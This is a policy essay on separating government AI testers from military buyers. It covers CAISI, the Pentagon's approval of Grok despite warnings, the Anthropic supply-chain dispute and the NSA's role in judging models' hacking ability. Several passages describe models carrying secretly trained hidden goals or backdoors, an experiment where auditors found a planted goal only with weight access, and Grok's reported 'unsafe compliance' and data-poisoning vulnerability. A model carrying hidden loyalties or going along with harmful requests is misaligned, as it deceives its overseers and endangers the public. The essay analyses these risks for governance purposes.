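# Separating government AI testers from military buyers

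## Why it matters whether the tester is also the buyer

Government AI testers are public bodies that evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and report what they find. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things such as breaking into a computer network or giving usable advice on a chemical weapon. Britain founded an institute for this work in November 2023, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces how its mandate narrowed within 15 months from safety in general to national security. The American counterpart, CAISI, is a center within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the longer name the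 center took in fall 2026, the center's staff make voluntary agreements with AI developers, lead unclassified evaluations, and concentrate on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Some of these agreements let the center test models before release, including those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

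Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy and use the same models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* notes that in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. On May 1 the Defense Department raised the number of AI vendors on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A government may therefore have one office testing whether a model is dangerous and another waiting to use it, and sometimes both report to the same person.

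### What a defense buyer wants

The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, puts speed first in its AI strategy of January 2026. The strategy tells the department's AI office to arrange with vendors for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. The Defense Secretary, who signed it, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment meaning how far a model does what people intend it to do. The strategy lists testing rules among the things that need clearing of "blockers", but because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", it treats the rules themselves as obstacles. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

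The buyer also wants few restrictions. AI companies publish usage policies that forbid certain applications, but the strategy calls for models without usage policies that limit lawful military use. It also calls for contracts to include the phrase "any lawful use".

A customer that depends on a few suppliers also has some reason to avoid embarrassing them in public. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the United States as one of the largest customers of a technology it cannot replicate or easily walk away from. President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" so that staff get these models "without delay".

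A military buyer can still care about testing. The June memorandum also requires rigorous testing, and the Council on Foreign Relations analysis describes it as requiring both speed and safeguards. However, Small Wars Journal (2026) pointed out that the memorandum drops its predecessor's several layers of review before deployment, and Kane and Chaudhry object that it neither makes a particular office responsible for assurance nor directs money to it. Their complaint is a little harsh, since the memorandum gives the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, but these officials also lead the organizations that buy the AI.

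### How the buyer's interest can bend a test

Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives engineers of ordinary training real help in designing a guided weapon, cutting months of work to a week. That is a danger to the public, because anyone who can get the model can get the help, but it is a selling point for a defense buyer. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, a panelist named Novotny described the military outlook, saying that the point of the armed forces, at some scale, is "to be less secure and a little bit more dangerous".

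The buyer's interpretation of a test can prevail without anyone falsifying anything, because the choices that matter are made before and after the measurement. Most of them look like ordinary administration.

One risk is that nobody runs the test. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed "conventional military capabilities" among the subjects for an interagency AI testing task force set up in November 2024. The list of risks on CAISI's current page does not include them. Both lists are only examples, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone dropped the subject, but the guided weapon would fall under the older list and not obviously under the newer one. A buyer's own tests start from its missions. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Defense Department and the intelligence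 director's office were seeking a system to check new models against "mission-specific benchmarks". The model in the example would do very well on a benchmark for weapons engineers. The Foundation for American Innovation makes the same point about hidden loyalties, which are goals that someone has secretly trained into a model. It argues that executive agencies have every reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but no reason to look for loyalty to themselves. This suggests that a buyer will test hardest for the failures that would hurt it.

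Even when both sides test the same behavior, they may score it in opposite ways. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, and counted any refusal to answer as a failure. This suits their purpose, because an officer who asks when the rules permit an attack needs an answer, and the researchers had screened the questions for violent content. In a public-safety test of help with weapons, though, a model passes by refusing. The models they tested rarely refused outright, but the researchers warn that a model can score high on general safety tests and still be of little use in operations.

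The scoring rule depends on how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr distinguished the risk to any single person from the risk of an event that kills many. He thought military organizations rely too heavily on the second measure because they are protecting the state, while democratic governments weigh both. If he is right, a military buyer can sincerely pass a model that the public would fail, so it matters much who sets the pass mark. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026 on testing models' hacking abilities, the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outsider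 can catch a mistake.

The timing of a test can matter as much as its scoring. A trial with human engineers takes weeks to set up, run and analyze. If the buyer installs the model on day 30 and a bad result arrives on day 40, the tester has to ask people to give up a tool they rely on, which is much harder than asking them to wait. The June order allows the government up to 30 days for its voluntary tests. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and finds that the order does not specify what happens if time runs out before the tests are finished.

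Secrecy is the hardest of these levers to police because there is often a good reason for it. A detailed report on the guided weapon would give the wrong readers the name of the model to use and the questions to ask. Officials usually compromise by writing an unclassified summary that they can publish. But classification also hides embarrassing details, and outsiders cannot tell whether something was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

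Finally, a finding may be timely and public and still change nothing. The Brennan Center reasons that because testing under the June order is voluntary, a developer could apparently release a model over the testers' objections, at some legal and financial risk. Governments can also act without testing. That same month, before the new classified tests existed, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

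Combining the two roles can also affect how developers train their models. Firms that depend on an agency learn to anticipate what it prefers, as the Foundation for American Innovation observes, even if no official pressures them. A company that knows its tester is also its customer may train its next model to please the customer. The conflict of interest will then have shaped the model itself, and even an honest test will come too late to undo that.

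### Seven protections

Most writing on conflicts of interest in AI testing focuses on private auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), for instance, borrows its remedies from financial audit. It recommends public registers of interests, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and audited company, and limits on selling other services. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted a ban on serving a developer and later auditing it. These rules fit a defense agency badly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological ones are harder to contain. The buyer's conflict resembles the political and ideological kind because its interest in the model is its mission, and officials can hardly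 recuse themselves from the purpose of their whole department.

The remaining option is to arrange the institutions so that the buyer's interest has fewer ways to influence the testing. Seven protections achieve most of this, and readers can check any testing body for each of them.

1. Appointment and removal: who chooses the tester's head, for how long, and on what grounds anyone can dismiss that person. A head whom the buyer can fire at will has to weigh every unwelcome finding against the job.

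2. Reporting line: the chain of officials to whom the tester answers and who can change or stop its findings. It can run to the buyer, to a different minister, to the legislature, or to two of these at once, as with the Pentagon's test director, who oversees realistic trials of weapons and reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress.

3. Budget: who sets the tester's money and posts. Starving an office is quieter than closing it. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports from a congressional audit.

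4. Access to models and secrets: whether the tester can demand the model, its inner workings and the relevant classified knowledge, or has to ask nicely. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training data found the goal, and a team that could only put questions to the model did not. Where access falls short, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would let a tester report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding.

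5. Publication: a duty to publish results, at least as an unclassified summary, on a date that the buyer does not control.

6. A duty to respond: a rule that whoever decides on the model must answer the finding in writing, and give reasons for going ahead against it. The June memorandum has a rule of this type for contracts. An agency head who keeps dealing with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies must report the exception in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. It has no such rule for an agency head who fields a model after a bad test.

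7. Placement: whether the tester sits in a civilian ministry, as CAISI does, or in a security ministry, as the NSA does. The minister at the top settles disputes between the tester and everyone else.

Placement is the easiest of the seven to see and probably the easiest to overrate, since the reports that worried Senator Budd concerned a civilian center. Legal form matters for all seven because the executive can withdraw a protection that exists only as policy. The Barrier Removal Board already has that power over testing rules. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues on these grounds for writing the center into law, which would at least make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate.

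### The case for keeping testers close

There is also a serious argument for involving the buyer in testing. In the guided weapon example, the tester has to know what weapon designers know and what is still secret to judge whether the model gives real help. A civilian team without security clearances may flag textbook material as dangerous or miss the one detail that matters. The people who can tell the difference mostly work for the buyer or its laboratories. That is why the initial members of NIST's task force included the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. A commentator at Lawfare thought it made "a lot of sense" to involve the intelligence agencies, given their expertise in cybersecurity and AI, though CAISI had a head start in building the means to test models.

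Another reason for armed forces to test the AI they buy is that its performance depends on the conditions of use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI systems can fail abruptly outside the settings in which people have checked them. For example, a weapon that passed its trials in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics, even if its training data covered both. Armed forces have the test ranges, operators and operational data to find this out. They also have a motive to test carefully, since soldiers stop using tools they have learned to distrust, a consequence of hurried testing that Kane and Chaudhry stress.

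Testers who work closely with the buyer may also have more influence over what it buys. A tester who attends the procurement meeting can hold up a contract before anyone signs it, while an outsider can only send a report. This is plausible but hard to verify, because private objections leave no public record, whether or not they succeed.

The argument from secret knowledge seems the strongest. It supports lending experts to the tester, but that doesn't require putting the buyer in charge. The task force, for example, had NSA members and a civilian chair. The argument from realistic conditions is sound when testing whether a system works in battle, but it has little bearing on who should judge the system's danger to everyone else. A duty to respond would give a separate tester some influence.

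The Federation of American Scientists suggests handing assessments to federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and take no money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. A second group would then check the NSA's standard at modest cost. But the centers work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be independent of AI developers but still tied to the buyer. A civilian tester that borrows clearances and analysts from the buyer has a milder form of the same problem, because the buyer can withdraw them unless a law guarantees access.

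## The Pentagon's AI office and the approval of Grok

The Defense Department does much of the testing of the AI it buys. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, has the job of speeding up the use of AI across the armed forces and also provides guidance on commercial models. In February 2026 the department reportedly agreed to let Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, onto its classified networks. By then staff in at least three parts of the government, including the Pentagon, had reportedly raised concerns about Grok. The approval shows that warnings can go unheeded when the people who receive them want the product.

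### The warnings about Grok

Most of the public account comes from *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*, which The Wall Street Journal published on February 27, 2026. The article relied largely on unnamed sources. The NSA's review is classified, so outsiders cannot check the reporting against it.

By this account, the AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok under President Biden. Its concerns included weak safeguards, the difficulty of tracing Grok's training data, and too little red teaming by xAI, which means attacking one's own system to find its flaws. In November 2024 the NSA reviewed several language models and found security problems in Grok that it did not find in others, including Anthropic's Claude. That finding discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

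In July 2025, the office changed course and gave xAI one of the department's four frontier AI contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited an NBC News report in which a former defense employee called xAI a late addition to the group.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, also examined Grok. A team there sent top officials a report on the model's safety problems. The team wrote that these problems went beyond rare cases and "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added filters Grok tended to go along with requests it should have refused. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also told the Journal that recent tests showed it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which bad or manipulated data corrupts what a model relies on.

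The team under Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command describing Grok's safety problems and questioning whether it met government standards and ethics. Johnson left in mid-February, partly out of concern that safety and governance had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. When the newspaper asked, Johnson did not confirm this and pointed to a farewell post praising a team "continually faced with impossible situations".

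Axios reported the deal for classified use on February 23. xAI had accepted the department's condition that the department could use the model for any lawful purpose. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told the Journal that the department was excited to have xAI, a "national champion", on board and looked forward to deploying Grok. GSA official Gruenbaum answered that the agency rigorously evaluates frontier models, had followed its procedures here, and stood by its decision to keep Grok "on schedule". In the quoted statements, neither official addressed the particular findings. xAI and Musk did not respond to the newspaper.

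On March 15 Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a copy of the agreement and an account of how the department had dealt with each concern. She also asked whether it had tested and evaluated Grok at all, and what would keep the model from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. Her letter is public but adds little independent evidence of Grok's flaws, because she takes the NSA and GSA findings from the Journal.

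### Where Grok's use stands

Grok's later use is better documented because of an environmental lawsuit. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing xAI over gas turbines that power its data centers, and the federal government has sided with the company. Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reported that the Justice Department supported its June 15 brief with a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Stanley said that Grok was already in use in Project Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting program, which had first run on Claude. He said Maven enabled US forces to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the Iran campaign, though the figure covers the whole system, not Grok's share of the work.

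On August 31 the department added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which already offered Google's Gemini. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the scale of the rollout. On October 12, xAI told a federal appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Both xAI and the government had a reason to stress how much the military needs Grok, since they were arguing against a suit that threatened its power supply. But the evidence that the military uses Grok for targeting no longer comes only from anonymous reporting.

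### Who tests models inside the department

Several bodies share the work of testing, and the clearest description of a test is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. Before anyone uses a new Claude model in operations, the department and outside cloud companies run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this work. Warren was in effect asking whether Grok had gone through anything similar.

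The approval that Grok needed for GenAI.mil concerns how safely a system stores and processes information. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for computing environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. A model can run in a very secure environment and still give bad advice about a target.

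Standards also differ between the armed services. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a study by a Navy officer, found that each service's testing authority decides for itself which statistical methods are valid, how large a sample it needs and which simulated attacks a system must withstand. If the Air Force certifies a maintenance model, the Navy does not even have to read the evidence. In March 2026, weeks after the reported Grok deal, the department and the intelligence director's office sought a shared testing system. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’*, officials wanted the system to work with any vendor's model, run automated attacks and include benchmarks that are hard to game.

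From late 2021, the head of the AI office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the office's predecessor, said the move signaled to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that closer ties to research would get AI from the laboratory to the battlefield sooner. Both of these arguments were about how to spread AI faster, and neither addressed whether the office would be free to report bad news about a model.

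That freedom looks narrow. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also negotiates with AI companies, as the Anthropic dispute shows. The January strategy has him set up the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing rules. So if the AI office finds fault with a model, its finding goes to an official who also has to obtain models and clear obstacles to their use.

The strategy's 30-day target for new models also makes thorough testing harder. Courtney found that all three services he studied routinely need three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks. To close the gap, the strategy gives the AI chief authority to make one part of the department quickly accept another's approval. This would avoid much duplicated work if everyone used the same standard of evidence. But while standards differ, a model could get approval from the least demanding service and then spread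 to the rest.

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, NSPM-11, added to the hurry by giving the Defense Secretary and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing rules. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes the memorandum's purpose as "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". Having several vendors could in principle help testing, since a buyer with alternatives is freer to reject a bad model. But the department used its alternatives for a different purpose in the case of Anthropic.

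### The dispute with Anthropic

Claude had a good record with the department. Anthropic had obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and since March 2025 military staff had used a special version called Claude Gov. In fall 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

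The argument was partly about what Claude could do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude's training and testing did not support its use in lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic was not a neutral judge of that claim, and its objection to surveillance rested on its values as well as on measurements. An independent tester could have examined the claim, but the two sides instead treated Claude's reliability in weapons as a contract term.

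Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. News of xAI's deal had come out the day before. Google and OpenAI then had approval only for unclassified work, according to The Wall Street Journal, so Grok was the nearest substitute on classified networks. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI strategist, doubted that Grok was as good as Claude. A bad official report on Grok that week would have weakened the department's position against Anthropic, so the department had a reason to want Grok approved regardless of how well it worked.

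Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Congress created the supply-chain risk label to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label, which he made formal on March 3. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

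Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The judge also noted that the government had not discussed in its record the department's own tests of each Claude model, or explained why those tests would miss such faults.

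Evaluation seems to have had little influence on the department's decisions about Grok and Claude. The department reportedly accepted Grok despite poor findings, and it excluded Claude without citing any. It may have had good test results for Grok that it did not make public, which would weaken this comparison.

The courts have split over the exclusion. On August 27 the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in a separate case under a 2018 procurement law. It held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought it was the Defense Secretary's job to weigh the risks of a new technology, according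 to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a win for Anthropic wouldn't settle whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, because that question isn't before the judges.

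### What Congress has required

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense act enacted two months before the Grok deal, requires the Defense Secretary to create a team for assessing AI models. The team must write a standard framework covering performance, documentation, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The deadline was June 1, 2026 for setting up the team and is June 1, 2027 for the framework. The department must use the framework to assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, when Grok will have been on classified work for almost two years.

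Congress put the head of the AI office in charge of the team. The other named members come from the offices that manage the department's technology, research and purchasing. The law does not name the Pentagon's test director, although the Secretary may add other offices. The team's stated purpose is both to evaluate models and to enable their "rapid development or procurement". Stanley, who leads the team, has praised under oath the "greatly increased operational efficiency" that Grok made possible, so it would be awkward for Stanley's office to report that Grok should never have passed.

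The duty to assess covers only major systems. These must have at least 500 users in the department each year, be tied to an information system whose failure would do serious harm, and support military operations or the department's other work. Systems still in research or testing don't count. Grok on GenAI.mil should easily meet the user threshold. A model that helps 40 analysts choose targets might not, depending on whether officials count the users of that tool or of the larger system around it. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, and want Congress to ask how the department will assess them.

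The law also sets no minimum score and no consequence for a bad result. The department must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but section 1533 does not require it to publish anything. Section 1061 of the same act is stricter. If the department waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days, in unclassified form, with its reasons. A similar rule for models approved against a tester's advice would have applied to Grok.

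Section 1533 requires the framework to include procedures for using assessments by agencies outside the department, which could include work by CAISI or a report like the GSA's. The purpose of these procedures is to let such assessments satisfy the department's own requirements. They would spare the department from repeating tests that a model has already passed, but the provision does not require anyone to respond to a failing result.

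Because the department can report its progress in closed briefings, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is on time. For example, the department had to create a related body, a committee on advanced AI, by April 1, 2026. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the committee existed. The model assessment team's remaining deadlines are in 2027 and later.

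The act protects some of the department's other testers more directly. Section 1507 bars the Defense Secretary from eliminating certain cybersecurity assessment teams without first giving Congress a formal certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Johnson's responsible-AI division would have been an obvious candidate for the same protection. Basumallik and colleagues report that by July the draft defense acts for fiscal 2027 contained provisions on autonomous weapons policy, AI purchasing and the AI of rival countries. They also urge Congress to consider standards for the small and experimental systems that section 1533 leaves out.

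### Would an independent tester have stopped the approval?

Separating testers from buyers would probably not have prevented Grok's approval on its own. The GSA does not report to the Pentagon, and the NSA, though part of the Defense Department, sits outside the AI office. If the reporting is right, both had found serious problems, and Johnson had sent memos raising similar concerns up the chain of command. So the department had warnings, but it also had strong reasons to go ahead, including its need for a supplier that accepted its terms.

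Some of the warnings had an effect. The NSA review discouraged parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. At the GSA, officials told staff to put xAI's logo on USAi, a site where federal employees try out different models. The logo went up, but the model was still missing in late February, largely because of safety concerns. The GSA team's findings seem to have kept Grok off a system, at least for a while, when someone who took them seriously still had the power to block it. An independent tester without that power might have written a better report and still met the same result as Johnson.

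A fair test might not have gone against Grok. The NSA review was 15 months old by the time of the deal, and AI companies replace their models much faster than that. The GSA's criticism concerned Grok without added filters, and the military could add its own. Some officials also found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games, where a more cautious model may be less suitable. Testing the version on offer could have shown which problems xAI had fixed and which remained. It would also have been fairer to xAI, since a company can hardly answer a classified finding that reaches the public through unnamed officials.

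Publication alone would have been a weak remedy. The main warnings appeared in a national newspaper four days after news of the deal, and a senator repeated them in March. Yet by June Grok was helping to select targets, and by September it was available to much of the department's workforce. Earlier publication might have done more, because Congress could have asked questions before the department committed itself. But nothing in the department's later conduct suggests that embarrassment would have been enough.

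A duty to respond might have changed the terms of the approval. If Hegseth had been required to explain in writing how the department had dealt with each finding, his staff would have had to check whether the data poisoning problem still existed before allowing Grok to be used for targeting. They might have limited Grok to war games in the meantime. Warren requested almost the same explanation in a letter, but it came three weeks after the reported deal, and the department does not have to answer a single senator's letter.

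## The National Security Agency as judge of frontier models

A little over three months after the reported Grok deal, President Trump gave the NSA the final say on which AI models are dangerously good at hacking. The agency was an obvious candidate because its staff break into foreign networks and protect American ones. Their reported review of Grok also suggests that a defense body can produce findings its own department does not want. But by several accounts the NSA also uses frontier models for hacking, so it now judges tools it wants to use.

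The order grew out of alarm over Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unnoticed software flaws. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test such models, and added that the administration's plans seemed to favor the spy agencies. Trump called off a first signing in May hours beforehand, saying that nothing should get in the way of the American lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reported that the testing period had been cut from 90 days in the May draft to 30, and that White House adviser David Sacks welcomed the change because AI labs could now take part "without delaying new model releases". The limit seems to have come from the labs' release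 schedules, not from an estimate of how long a good test takes.

### How section 3 works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives three officials 60 days to build the testing system. They are the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which protects civilian government networks). They must consult the national cyber director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the President's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency). NIST can therefore comment on the test but is not responsible for building it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced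 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark, although the order's wording gives the three officials equal standing.

They first have to build a classified benchmarking process. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities", and they also have to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". For instance, they might give each model the same hundred programs with hidden flaws, count how many it breaks into without help, and set the threshold at 40. The real tasks and threshold are secret.

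The order gives the NSA director the final decision on something important, but its wording doesn't make clear what. "Such a determination", the order reads, "shall be made by the Director of NSA". The Federation of American Scientists takes this to mean deciding whether each model meets the threshold, as do Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The words could equally mean choosing the threshold, and the letter from the Office of Senator Budd seems to apply them to the sharing of assessments with developers.

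Before deciding, the director consults the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and "other representatives of the Department of War, as appropriate". Commerce had to be consulted while the test was being developed, but it isn't on this list. The Defense Department is, even though the NSA is already part of it. So the order invites the military buyer to advise on each decision but doesn't guarantee that the civilian tester will be consulted.

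The three builders also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can use it to ask whether a model still in development crosses the threshold. If it does, the company can give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies that need to fix their software before attackers get the same tool. The company could offer less time, such as a week, and it can choose the partners together with the government. Public release may come later still.

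Giving access to a model is voluntary, but Christopher Koopman, who heads a policy group called the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a developer who declines the program can't decline the label. The order doesn't explain how the NSA would judge a model whose developer refuses to hand it over. Presumably it would have to wait until the model was on sale, when the warning would be much less useful.

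The label carries no penalty, and it marks a model as worth having as well as dangerous. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals and local utilities get covered frontier models, where appropriate, to defend themselves.

Under its final clause, Section 3 cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause restricts the government less than it seems to. The President could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, as Just Security observed, and the order invokes none. The clause also limits only "this section", so it does not affect the government's other powers over AI companies. A developer could hardly sue over a breach, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

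### A framework that only participants can read

The White House met its deadline, by its own account. On August 3 an official said the framework was complete, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Staff reviewed the final version with companies the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it, and only participating companies would see the details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

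The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, though the White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The order lists the subjects the framework should cover: confidentiality, protection against insiders who might leak or steal a model, intellectual property, and limits on what the government may do with a model it receives. Those limits bear directly on the conflict of interest. The NSA gets no private benefit from early access if it may use a model only for testing, but if the terms allow other uses, it gets a month's free trial of the model. People outside the process can't tell which uses the terms allow.

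Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the White House told developers the program would not include open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. This exclusion is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw or repair a closed model after a bad test, but it cannot recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it.

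Events also cast doubt on the word "voluntary". The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it widely. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could miss the threat. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already reached the same conclusion in June. Officials held back both companies' models because of their hacking ability before the official benchmark for measuring that ability was due.

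A December 6 report suggests that the system has since become stricter. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime. If the report is right, fears that a military tester would approve every model were wrong, at least for hacking risks. But the article identifies neither the rejected models nor the sources for the claim that they were rejected, and it attributes the rejections to "the administration", not to the NSA. It is also unclear whether officials kept the models from the public or only from government use.

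### Does the NSA use the models it judges?

The NSA is well documented as a user of frontier models, although most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. On the record, its officials have said more about what they want than about what they have. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that deputy director Tim Kosiba told a conference in August that "we want access to all the models". Kosiba did not name the models already in use. "Access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government network or receiving a model for a security test. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026) reported that in September the agency's cybersecurity chief, David Imbordino, spoke of using AI to sort through the data the NSA collects, which includes intercepted communications and signals from foreign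 radar.

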